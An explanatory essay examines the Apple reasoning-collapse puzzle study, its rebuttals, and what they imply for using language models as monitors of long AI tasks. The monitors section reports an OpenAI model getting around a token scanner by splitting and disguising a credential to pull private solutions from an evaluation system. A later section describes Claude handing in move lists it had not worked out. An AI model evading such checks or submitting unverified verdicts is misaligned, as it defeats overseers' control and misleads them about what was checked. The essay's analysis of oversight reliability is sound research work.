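# What reasoning-collapse findings imply for trusting models on long-horizon oversight tasks

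## Reasoning models, the puzzle tests and what an oversight task asks

AI companies now use language models to supervise other language models. One model writes code or runs experiments for hours, and another reads what it did and decides whether it may continue. The supervised work keeps getting longer and harder. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) reported that models which do well on small puzzles drop to near-zero accuracy once the puzzles pass a certain size, a drop now generally called collapse. This raises the question of whether we should rely on a model to check a job that runs for days if it can fail that abruptly when a puzzle gains a few pieces.

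The question combines three claims that need separate evidence: that models fail on large puzzles, that they fail on long real-world tasks, and that they fail at checking work on such tasks. A model could fail on large puzzles and still be able to check long work. Checking a finished puzzle solution only requires comparing each move with the rules, without any planning.

### Working, answers and token budgets

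A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever tended to score well. OpenAI describes its reasoning models as learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use Claude models, gives the example of a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In its working, the model divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, then divides 147 by 21 and gets a remainder of 0, so the divisor is 21. It then writes the answer with a tidy explanation for the reader. A model that answers in a single pass can't do scratch work or change approach halfway.

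A model's working and its answer are separate pieces of text, and users often see only the answer. Anthropic never releases the raw working. It offers a summary written by a different model, and on its newest models even the summary is hidden unless the programmer asks for it. OpenAI's guide, *Reasoning models*, describes a similar arrangement. The developers can read the full text, but it is not a transcript of the computation inside the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a comparison of working and answers in 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download), calls the working a second channel of generated text. The models mentioned hints planted in the questions more often in their working than in their answers, so the working is the better text for a supervisor to read. The comparison does not settle whether the working faithfully reflects how the model reached its decision.

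Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may produce in one response. The model's working and its answer both count toward this budget, and Anthropic calls its limit a hard cap on the two combined. The working can take up most of the budget. In one sample response in OpenAI's guide, it accounts for 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens. A model can therefore use up its whole budget before it writes any answer, so OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

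The effect can distort a test. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) includes an experiment that turned on reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen3 models without changing the token limit. Scores often fell on three of six sets of questions, mostly because the models hit the limit before answering. A grader who looked only at the scores might conclude that reasoning had made the models worse. The Apple study gave the Claude and DeepSeek models a much higher limit of 64,000 tokens, though some of its puzzles also have very long answers.

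### The four puzzles

Each puzzle has a size, N, which the experimenter can increase one step at a time without changing the rules. The model receives the rules in a prompt and must return a complete list of moves in a fixed format. A simulator then runs the moves in order, and a single illegal move makes the whole answer wrong.

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the left peg, largest at the bottom, and the solver must rebuild the stack on the right peg. Only one disk moves at a time, it must come from the top of its peg, and it may never land on a smaller disk. This is the solution for three disks, with disk 1 the smallest and each stack written from the bottom up:

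| Move | Action | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 2 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | Disk 1, left to right | 3 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | Disk 2, left to middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Disk 1, right to middle | 3 | 2 1 | empty |
| 4 | Disk 3, left to right | empty | 2 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Disk 1, middle to left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | Disk 2, middle to right | 1 | empty | 3 2 |
| 7 | Disk 1, left to right | empty | empty | 3 2 1 |

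To move N disks, the solver shifts the top N − 1 to the middle peg, moves the largest disk, and then shifts the N − 1 onto it. The largest disk moves only once, at the halfway point, and each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution therefore has 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 31 for five, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Checker Jumping is a puzzle played on a row of squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue checkers on the right and one empty square between them. The two colors must swap places. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump forward into it over exactly one checker of the other color, but it can't move backward. With one checker of each color, red slides to the middle, blue jumps over it, and red slides to the end.

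The shortest solution with N checkers a side has (N+1)^2 − 1 moves. Every red checker must pass every blue one, and they can pass only by jumping, so there are N^2 jumps. Each of the 2N checkers has to travel N + 1 squares, for a total of 2N(N+1) squares. Jumps cover two squares each, which leaves 2N squares to cover by sliding one square at a time. The total is N^2 + 2N moves, which equals (N+1)^2 − 1. Four checkers a side need 24 moves and ten need 120, so the solution length grows far more slowly than in Tower of Hanoi.

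In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too, because the agents fear that rivals will poach their clients. This rule applies on both banks and in the boat. The boat cannot cross empty, and it holds two people when there are two or three pairs and three when there are more. Two pairs need five crossings and three pairs need eleven. Shojaee and colleagues give no general formula for the number of crossings, but they observe that it grows roughly in proportion to N.

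Blocks World begins with N lettered blocks in two stacks and room for a third. The solver must gather all the blocks into one stack in a set order, moving only the top block of a stack each time. Here too, the length of the shortest solution grows roughly in proportion to N. In the four-block version, A sits under B in the first stack and C sits under D in the second. The goal is a single stack in the first position with D, B, C, A from bottom to top. This takes seven moves, the same number as Tower of Hanoi with three disks, but the moves are of a different kind.

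### More steps, harder steps, more to read

Adding disks to Tower of Hanoi makes it harder almost entirely by making the solution longer. A simple routine works at any size: the solver moves the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction on every odd move, and makes the only legal move of another disk on every even move. Later moves take no more ingenuity than early ones, but the solver must keep its place and avoid mistakes. A similar oversight task might be to confirm that each of 4,000 commands in a log stayed inside the folder an agent had permission to use. Each check is trivial, but a single mistake could let a bad command through.

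Blocks World makes the individual step harder. In the four-block version, the better opening puts B on top of D, which looks like a step backward. If the solver makes the obvious move and puts B on the empty space, it then needs at least eight moves. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply to the Apple study, Lawsen (2025) notes that choosing a Tower of Hanoi move is trivial, whereas finding the shortest Blocks World solution is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Lawsen also says the number of available moves grows with the square of the number of blocks, but the three stacks in the Apple layout never allow more than six legal moves. The difficulty there lies in foreseeing what a move will obstruct later. A comparable oversight task is reviewing a ten-line change to an encryption routine, where a reviewer could spend all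 day on very little code and still miss the weakness.

A task can also get harder because there is more to read, even if the number and difficulty of its steps stay the same. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measure a task's length by its number of steps and treat the amount of text in front of the model as a separate possible cause of error. Suppose a reviewer has to establish whether a client ever allowed an agent to delete an old database, and the permission, if it exists, is one sentence in three weeks of messages. The reasoning is easy once the reviewer has found that sentence.

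The puzzles test this kind of difficulty only indirectly. A prompt for ten disks is barely longer than a prompt for three, and the model itself writes the text that accumulates. Most real oversight combines all of these difficulties, which is one reason to be careful about applying a number measured on a puzzle to a workplace.

### Monitors and agents

Oversight here means checking or supervising an AI system's work, and a model can do it in two roles. As a monitor, it reads another system's plans, actions or reasoning and approves or flags them. As an agent, it investigates what happened by taking many steps, usually with tools.

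OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company built a monitor for long sessions. It had been internally testing a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one session, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation system. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token (a digital credential). The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and reassembled them only when the program ran, so the complete token never passed through the scanner.

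Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions is no longer enough when a model works for hours, days or weeks. It paused access and built a monitor that reviews whole sessions. If the monitor flags a possible attempt to get around a restriction, it can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume the session if it was a false alarm. By September 2026, OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described universal monitoring of this kind, covering the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Such a monitor must read a lot of text and connect details that may be far apart.

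The agent's role is closer to a detective's. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was deploying multi-stage automated investigators to track its models' reasoning, tool use and possible safety violations in real time. They work alongside classifiers that read a model's internal signals. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the flagged process stops. A multi-stage investigator has a long task because it must repeatedly choose which record to open and decide what the record means. If it wrongly clears an account at the second stage, it may spend all the later stages looking in the wrong place. A limit on long chains of steps therefore threatens an agent directly, while the link to a monitor is less direct and needs its own evidence.

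### Three explanations of the drop

The Apple team argues that reasoning models fail beyond a certain level of complexity because their reasoning itself breaks down. Lawsen attributes the apparent failures to output limits and faulty test design. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models plan the right steps but make mistakes in executing them.

The right remedy for a company setting up a monitor depends on which of these explanations is correct. If reasoning has a ceiling, a sufficiently complex case would defeat the monitor however large its token budget, and the company would have to find that ceiling before a real case exceeded it. If the tests were at fault, the puzzle scores are weak evidence about monitors either way, and the practical lesson is to leave enough room for an answer. If the problem is slips in execution, it would be the easiest of the three to address, since the company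 could split a long review into short stretches and have something else check each one.

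## The case that reasoning fails beyond a certain difficulty

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple begin by questioning mathematics tests, which had supplied much of the evidence for reasoning models' abilities. On MATH-500, a widely used set of problems, they found that ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models given the same number of tokens. The reasoning models pulled ahead on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and further ahead on the 2025 one. Either the newer problems rewarded reasoning more, or fewer of them had leaked into the training data. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024 while the models did worse, which suggests leakage. Puzzles avoid this ambiguity because an experimenter can make them harder without changing anything else, for example by adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi.

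### The experiments

The main comparison paired models that reason before answering with counterparts that answer directly. One pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on and off, and the other was DeepSeek R1, which reasons, and DeepSeek V3, which does not. Researchers could read the reasoning of Claude and R1 at the time. OpenAI hid its models' reasoning, so the team could only grade o3-mini's answers and count its tokens.

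Each model attempted every puzzle 25 times at each size. For each wrong answer, the simulator recorded where the first illegal move occurred. A model that fails all 25 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 11% (at 95% confidence), so a score of zero means success was rare at best.

Shojaee and colleagues describe three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero, so longer reasoning had moved the collapse to larger puzzles but had not prevented it. The team found the same three ranges when it gave both kinds of model equal numbers of tokens, which let the ordinary models make more attempts, and counted a success if any attempt was right.

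The solution length at which models collapsed varied enormously from puzzle to puzzle. These are the typical points, though the exact size depended on the model:

| Puzzle | Size at collapse | Shortest solution at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 255 moves |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers a side | 24 moves |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 crossings |
| Blocks World | about 30 blocks | at least 30 moves |

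R1 lasted slightly longer on Tower of Hanoi, solving 18.2% of attempts with eight disks and collapsing at nine. Its accuracy declined much more gradually in Blocks World, falling to 44.1% with only four blocks but not collapsing until 30.

The models' token use also rose with puzzle size until roughly the point of collapse and then fell, although they were well below their output limits. It fell most sharply in o3-mini and least sharply in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues call this drop in effort "particularly concerning", because it suggests a limit that a bigger token budget can't raise. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar mismatch in other studies, in which models write far too much on simple problems and reason too little on complex ones.

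If a monitor behaved this way, it would leave a larger token budget unused in the cases that needed it. But token counts alone don't show whether a model failed because it stopped early or stopped early because it had found no way forward.

### What the working contains

The team also looked for solutions inside Claude's reasoning. They instructed the model to write a complete list of moves whenever it considered a solution. A program could then extract each list, record how far into the reasoning it appeared, and run it through the simulator.

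With one to three disks, Claude usually found a correct list early and then tried incorrect ones. With four to seven disks, incorrect lists tended to come first, and accuracy improved slightly toward the end. With eight or more, hardly any lists were correct at any point. In failed attempts, Claude often settled on an early wrong answer and used the rest of its tokens on it.

The finding about easy puzzles is probably overstated. The program ignored repeats of a list it had already recorded, so after Claude found the right answer, only wrong lists were counted. In a two-disk example that the team reproduces, Claude solves the puzzle at once and then restates the solution six times, wasting tokens but never abandoning the right answer. The result for eight or more disks is more informative because it rules out the possibility that Claude found a correct solution in its working but copied it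 out badly.

Another example, from River Crossing with two pairs, is directly relevant to checking. Claude considers three legal ways to begin and rejects each for breaking a rule that it doesn't break. It then settles on an answer that does break the rule, because the third crossing leaves the first actor on the far bank with the second actor's agent while the first actor's own agent is still on the near bank. Claude declares this solution correct. The prompt had included a valid solution to the two-pair puzzle to illustrate the answer format, and that solution opens with two moves that Claude rejected. A single transcript chosen for illustration can't establish how often this happened, but it shows a model misapplying a simple rule in both directions, with false alarms and a missed violation in one short piece of working.

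### The supplied algorithm and the uneven errors

In a further experiment, the team added a step-by-step procedure for Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. This should have helped, because devising a method should take much more computation than carrying one out. But accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the study, explained the result's significance in a message that Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime critic of neural networks, published in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* in June 2025. According to Mirzadeh, the team's objection to the models was that "their process is not logical and intelligent", not that they have limits, since people have limits too.

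Tower of Hanoi is so well known that the models may have already learned the procedure, so including it in the prompt may have added nothing. The November 2025 revision of the study therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no meaningful improvement. But the Checker Jumping procedure, unlike the one for Tower of Hanoi, doesn't specify which move is right. The model has to try each possible move in turn and back up when it gets stuck, so it still has to do all the searching. The Checker Jumping result is therefore weak evidence that models can't follow steps they have been given.

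The Tower of Hanoi result is better evidence for that, but it also complicates the case for a failure of reasoning. If a model is given the method and still fails, the problem seems to be execution, as Sinha and colleagues argue. Shojaee and colleagues partly agree, concluding that the models are limited both in finding a strategy and in carrying out and checking its steps.

With ten disks, models sometimes made more than 100 correct moves before their first error, but with 12 disks they sometimes went wrong before move 50. A solver applying one fixed routine should get equally far in both puzzles, because the first 1,023 moves of their shortest solutions are identical. To free the largest of 12 disks, the solver must first move the other 11 to the middle peg, and to do that it must first move the top ten to the right peg, which is the whole ten-disk puzzle.

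Random slips could explain why a model succeeds in one attempt and fails in the next, but slips at a steady rate don't fit Claude's results with seven and eight disks. The eighth disk roughly doubles the number of moves, from 127 to 255, so a steady slip rate would make the success rate with eight disks roughly the square of the rate with seven. Shojaee and colleagues report accuracy above 50% on Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves, and Marcus gives Claude's score with seven disks as under 80%. Claude should therefore have solved between 25% and 64% of the eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none. R1's results are weaker evidence because its 18.2% success rate with eight disks predicts about 3% with nine, which 25 attempts can't distinguish from zero. Something about Claude's behavior must have changed between seven disks and eight, and this is the best support in the Apple data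 for a real threshold. The calculation can't identify what changed, which might be the model's reasoning or its response to a request for a very long answer.

Claude was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves and where it typically went wrong by about the fourth crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so the models had little to learn from. On this view, a model's success depends more on how familiar the puzzle is than on how much computation it requires.

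That explanation is plausible, but the team could not inspect the training data to test it. The two puzzles also differ in how much searching they require. Anyone who knows the Tower of Hanoi routine can make each move without searching, while each crossing in the other puzzle requires choosing passengers that won't cause trouble later. Still, the comparison shows that the number of steps is a poor predictor of where a model will fail.

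### From the puzzles to a limit on reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that current models "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Laid out step by step, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Adding pieces leaves the rules unchanged, so a solver with a general method for small puzzles also has one for large puzzles.
2. The models solve small puzzles and almost never solve large ones.
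3. They fail with tokens to spare, and their first errors come early in the answer, so they aren't running out of room.
4. They fail at about the same size when the prompt contains the algorithm, so they don't fail merely for want of a method.
5. They fail on an 11-move puzzle and succeed on a 31-move one, so length alone is not the cause.
6. They therefore lack a general method, and rely on patterns from training that stop working beyond a certain point.

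The argument is weakest in the step from the evidence to the conclusion, because a model could have a general method but apply it unreliably. The finding that supplying the algorithm doesn't help fits that explanation just as well. To rule it out, the uneven errors and the River Crossing failures would have to show something worse than unreliability. They point that way, but the uneven errors could partly reflect chance, and the River Crossing failures could reflect the difficulty of the individual crossings. Critics also dispute the claim that the models had enough output space. The revised study responds to them and drops some of the largest puzzles.

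The team acknowledges that its four puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning and may not represent real-world problems or those that depend on knowledge. It also notes that most of the experiments used commercial models whose internals it could not examine. The method requires a simulator that can check every step, and the team warns that its analysis may not transfer to less structured work where no such check is possible. Much oversight work is of this kind, since no simulator can determine, for example, whether an agent's decision to delete a file was consistent with what its client wanted.

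In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, warns against treating a model's working as a record of its thinking. In 2025, his laboratory replaced a model's correct working with incorrect or irrelevant text and found that performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. If that result holds generally, the Apple analysis of Claude's working describes the text Claude produced and supports only cautious conclusions about the process behind it. The accuracy results don't depend on the working.

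### Marcus's defense and the evidence since

Marcus connects the Apple results to an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalize well within the range of their training examples and break down outside it. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* he concedes that the Apple case is weaker because many people also fail Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He replies that people built computers precisely to do long, tedious calculations without error, and that nobody will get far with AI safety without that kind of reliability.

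In response to a week of rebuttals, Marcus published a fuller defense, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, also in June 2025. He agrees that output limits would have kept some models from writing out the solution for 12 disks, and that the Apple team should have dealt with this. But the models also failed with eight disks, where the 255 moves fit easily. He also agrees that models can sometimes solve the puzzles by writing a program, and counts this in favor of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and code. He adds that the test was meant to find out whether the model understands the puzzle, much as a mathematics teacher may forbid calculators.

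His most important point for oversight is about model size. He accepts that bigger models might do better, but argues that nobody can say in advance which model is big enough for which problem. A model that handles six disks appears to have mastered the puzzle and then collapses by eight, so its users are left, in his words, "having to test everything, all the time". This argument holds even if Shojaee and colleagues are wrong about the cause. A company whose monitor has passed every test on short sessions still needs some reason to think it will cope with longer ones, whether the monitor's weakness lies in reasoning or in execution.

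Some of the later evidence that Marcus cites is weaker. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), he says that a Tufts University study by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz vindicates the Apple team. The study tested robot-control models on a version of Tower of Hanoi that uses blocks. The best model succeeded 34% of the time with three blocks, and none succeeded with four. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks and 78% with four. However, robot-control models are not reasoning models of the kind Apple tested, and these already failed most of the time on the smallest puzzle. The hybrid was also built for the task, as Marcus acknowledges.

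In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus also cites a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, which finds that significant failures persist even in seemingly simple situations. He takes the survey as proof that reasoning remains a core problem. A catalog of failures helps show what to test, but it can't establish how common the failures are or whether they share a cause.

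*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more careful support. It tested models on a range of tasks with strict rules and adjustable difficulty. On most tasks, performance held steady until difficulty passed a task-specific threshold, then dropped rapidly. Just below that threshold, models would state a rule correctly and then break it, lose track of the current state of the problem, or stop too soon. At the highest levels, their answers were often invalid or incomplete despite large token budgets. According to the study, this means that the models' reasoning becomes unreliable, not that it stops. The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger one in the Apple paper.

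In the Quanta Magazine essay, Kambhampati similarly thinks the Apple experiments exposed what he calls an inference horizon, the limit of what a model's training enables it to follow step by step. Newer models have extended that horizon unevenly, and he suspects they usually do so by drawing on more examples rather than by learning the underlying algorithm.

All the models in the Apple study have long been superseded, so its collapse points don't show where a current model would fail, or whether it would fail on these puzzles at all. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results came from a training quirk in obsolete models and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. GPT-5.4, which is slightly older, was nearly perfect on one kind of logic question up to a size of 1,024. But *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026)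 found that at 2,048 it answered only 65% of logically equivalent versions correctly, even though it didn't run out of tokens.

Marcus has become less certain about what the newest systems can do. After OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the unreleased model behind them might be a real step toward general intelligence, or might owe its success to methods that work only where a computer can verify the answer. He argued that OpenAI had disclosed too little for outsiders to tell.

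## The case that the tests were at fault

Critics of the Apple study mostly accepted its scores but disputed what had caused them. The best-known rebuttal is Lawsen's June 2025 comment, which lists "C. Opus" as first author because the Claude Opus model wrote most of it. Lawsen, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, meant it as a joke. timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes his later admission that readers had mistaken "obvious satire" for real research, and The Decoder reported that the comment was full of errors. But some of the objections were sound. Shojaee and colleagues answered them in an appendix to their revised paper and removed some of the puzzles.

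### Room for the answer

Lawsen's first objection is that the models ran out of tokens. The original comment assumed that a model must write out the whole list of moves again at every step. At 5 tokens a move, a puzzle with N disks would then take about 5 × (2^N − 1)^2 tokens, or more than 80,000 for seven disks. This can't be right, because Claude solved over half of the seven-disk puzzles with a limit of 64,000. The corrected comment counts each move once, at about 10 tokens for three numbers and their punctuation. On that count, a budget of 64,000 tokens allows the following:

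| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Full lists that fit in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

A complete answer is therefore impossible only with 13 or more disks. Twelve disks are also a problem in practice, because the Apple prompt told models to write out in full any solution they considered in their working. Writing the list of moves once in the working and again in the answer would take about 82,000 tokens, which is more than the model had room for. But Claude collapsed at eight disks, where it had room to write the list 25 times. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles from the revised paper, and the remaining results still show the collapse.

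### Models that stop early

The corrected comment relies instead on the claim that models stop on their own before they reach the limit. Lawsen's evidence is a rerun by a Twitter user, in which a model broke off a Tower of Hanoi solution with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". An automatic grader would count this as a failure, even if the model could have continued.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models make a wrong move long before length could matter. With eight disks, the first error typically comes around move 40 of 255, after only about 400 tokens, though elsewhere in the appendix they put it nearer move 50. If a model had deliberately cut its list short, the moves it did list would be correct, so the reply rules out deliberate shortening as the explanation.

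The models may also have failed the largest puzzles because they gave up on working through the moves. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reran the Tower of Hanoi test and read the responses. In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, Chan (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded to puzzles of nine or more disks by stating that they would take too many tokens. It then gave the correct algorithm and wrote an incorrect list in the requested format without working it out. Such a list could easily contain an early mistake like those the Apple team found. This behavior would also explain why the models used fewer tokens on the largest puzzles. Chan suggests that it comes from training, in which developers reward models for solving math problems and writing code, but hardly ever for carrying out a program by hand.

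Chan saw this from nine disks, though, and Claude had already collapsed at eight. *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* quotes Sean Goedecke, who found that models decide early on that "hundreds of algorithmic steps" are too many to attempt. That might explain the collapse at eight disks, which require 255 moves, but it can't plausibly explain Checker Jumping, where the models collapsed on a puzzle of 24 moves, or about 240 tokens. Counting the refusals at each size would settle the question for Tower of Hanoi. The published scores aren't enough, partly because the team discarded responses that didn't follow the requested format, which probably removed outright refusals and kept careless lists.

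For oversight, the behavior may matter more than the dispute about puzzles. Chan calls it "evidence of good judgment", and it would be in a person who then wrote a script, but Claude also handed in a list that it hadn't worked out. If a monitor did the same with a log of 4,000 commands, it would return a verdict in the proper form, and software that read only the verdict couldn't detect that the log had gone unchecked. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026) describes similar behavior in a checking task, where a model told to trace a program step by step sometimes skipped the trace and concluded that the program was incorrect.

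### Bad luck in sampling

A long answer could also fail by chance. A model normally picks each token at random, favoring the more likely ones, so a list of thousands of tokens gives it many opportunities to pick a wrong one. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek R1 at temperature zero and it did worse, collapsing at eight disks instead of nine, and in Blocks World at four blocks instead of 30.

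Unlucky token picks therefore didn't cause the collapse, at least in R1. The Blocks World result is less dramatic than it looks. A model gives much the same answer every time at temperature zero, so 25 attempts amount to little more than one. With sampling on, R1 had solved only 44.1% of its attempts at four blocks, so it isn't very surprising that its most likely answer was wrong. Running the model at temperature zero also doesn't rule out small errors that build up over a long list, since the most likely token can be wrong too.

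### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's most damaging objection concerns River Crossing. The original study tested puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which have no solution. Efimova (2018) proves this in *River Crossing Problems* for an older form of the puzzle, with jealous husbands instead of agents and wives instead of actors.

The proof depends on the fact that once there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent, because some other agent is always present. People can therefore cross only as complete pairs. The boat has room for one pair, and a pair has to bring it back, so the solver makes no progress. The only way to avoid this is to send all the agents still on the near bank across in a single trip, but the boat holds only three people.

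That would work if enough pairs were already across, but at most two can stay on the far bank once the boat has returned. The solver can get a third pair over by sending three actors ahead and then their three agents, but either a pair or all three agents must then row back. If there are five pairs, having two across leaves three agents on the near bank, and they all fit in the boat. If there are six, it leaves four agents, one more than the boat can hold.

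Shojaee and colleagues removed these sizes. They point out that the models begin to fail at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings, so the collapse doesn't depend on the impossible puzzles. They are right, although the original zeros at six pairs and above were not evidence about the models' ability. Lawsen also claims that the models lost marks for correctly recognizing that no solution existed, but gives no example of a model recognizing this. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), an independent rerun, also criticizes the use of unsolvable puzzles.

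The Apple team suspects that the models failed at three pairs because the web has few worked examples, but Chan found plenty, including on Wikipedia, under names such as "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". The models seemed to do a lot better when the prompt used those names instead of actors and agents. Sometimes they gave a correct answer even though their working had failed to reach one. Chan offers this as the best argument for the Apple team's side, because it suggests that the models had memorized a solution. This matters when choosing a monitor, because a good score on a familiar kind of case may not carry over to the same case in different words.

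### Writing a program instead

Lawsen asked models for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, to separate knowing the method from writing out the moves. Listing the moves would take about 328,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote the function in fewer than 5,000, with "very high accuracy". Lawsen gives no accuracy figures and admits in a footnote that there were too few trials for a reliable sample. The result is still easy to believe, because the program is a few lines long and a standard exercise in programming courses. But it isn't very informative, because a model could reproduce such a program from memory.

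That would also explain why the models did no better when Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt. According to Chan, the models already have the algorithm, and the difficulty is carrying it out by hand for hundreds of steps. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether to call this a failure of reasoning than about what happened.

Writing a program and carrying it out seem to be separate abilities. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) compared having a computer run a model's program with having a model work through the program itself. The computer got 48.84% of the answers right, about 31 percentage points more than the model. Only the computer reached the right answer on a third of the problems, and only the model did on fewer than 2%. The main experiments don't fully cover the strongest reasoning models, so the gap may be smaller for those.

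Lawsen's test therefore shows that models can state the method, but not whether they can follow it, which a supervisor often needs to do. For example, knowing that a script is meant to clear out old backups isn't enough to establish which files it deleted last night. In an example from *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, a model correctly outlined a program's main steps but couldn't trace them through to an output when the program involved large lists of numbers. A monitor that can run code may be able to avoid such tracing, but the system under test is then the model combined with a tool for running code.

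### Solution length and difficulty

Lawsen also objects to measuring difficulty by the number of moves, because River Crossing requires search and Tower of Hanoi, which takes more moves, does not. The comment wrongly describes River Crossing as NP-hard, though the objection doesn't depend on that. According to Chan, NP-hardness is known only for a generalized version with arbitrary rules about who may be left together.

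Shojaee and colleagues reply that such classifications describe how puzzles behave as they grow very large, but the models collapsed on small ones. They say the search space for River Crossing with three pairs is vastly smaller than the one for Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. The number of possible positions supports this claim, since three pairs and a boat have 44 safe arrangements under the rules Efimova sets out, while eight disks have 3^8, or 6,561.

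But anyone who knows the Tower of Hanoi routine can ignore those 6,561 arrangements, so their number doesn't make it more surprising that Claude solved the longer puzzle and failed the shorter one. The team says it uses puzzle size mainly to track how a model does as a single puzzle gets larger, not to compare puzzles. That is sensible, but it weakens the comparison between the two puzzles as evidence that the models reason inconsistently.

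### Chan on general claims about reasoning

Chan argues that even if the Apple results were sound, they wouldn't show that language models can't reason in general. Chan places the study in a tradition dating to the late 1960s, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a neural network with a single layer can't represent a simple logical function, which networks with more layers can represent. Chan says critics in this tradition admit that neural networks do impressive things, then find a simple problem on which the networks fail and conclude that the impressive things were an illusion.

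That conclusion follows only if reasoning is all or nothing. Chan thinks people and models both rely heavily on learned shortcuts, as people do when they catch a ball without solving differential equations. The useful question, in Chan's view, is how well the shortcuts carry over to new work. Chan would expect to make a mistake writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks, and would write a script instead.

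Marcus wrote that he wouldn't entrust global infrastructure to a system that can't do arithmetic. Chan answers that a model with a code interpreter can do the arithmetic, and that noticing when a program would do the job better is a form of intelligence. Chan grants that there may be a limit on how many steps a model can carry out without code, but calls this "a very different claim" from a general inability to reason.

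The distinction is right, but the narrower claim still casts doubt on using models for some kinds of oversight. Checking 4,000 commands one by one is the sort of long, dull procedure that the models failed at. Other kinds of oversight, such as judging whether a plan makes sense, may depend much more on the shortcuts Chan has in mind. Chan also lists weaknesses that would make a better critique of language models, including worse performance on very long texts and false statements about what a cited source contains. Both are more directly relevant to a monitor than Tower of Hanoi is.

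### Which objections hold up

The Apple team dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi ones. The objection to comparing puzzles by solution length is also valid, and the team partly accepts it. The token limit doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the answer takes 4% of the budget. Lawsen's program isn't evidence against the collapse either, because it tests a different ability. Chan's finding that Claude would abandon a long procedure and submit an answer anyway is the most serious challenge to the Apple team's interpretation, and the reply about early wrong moves doesn't answer it.

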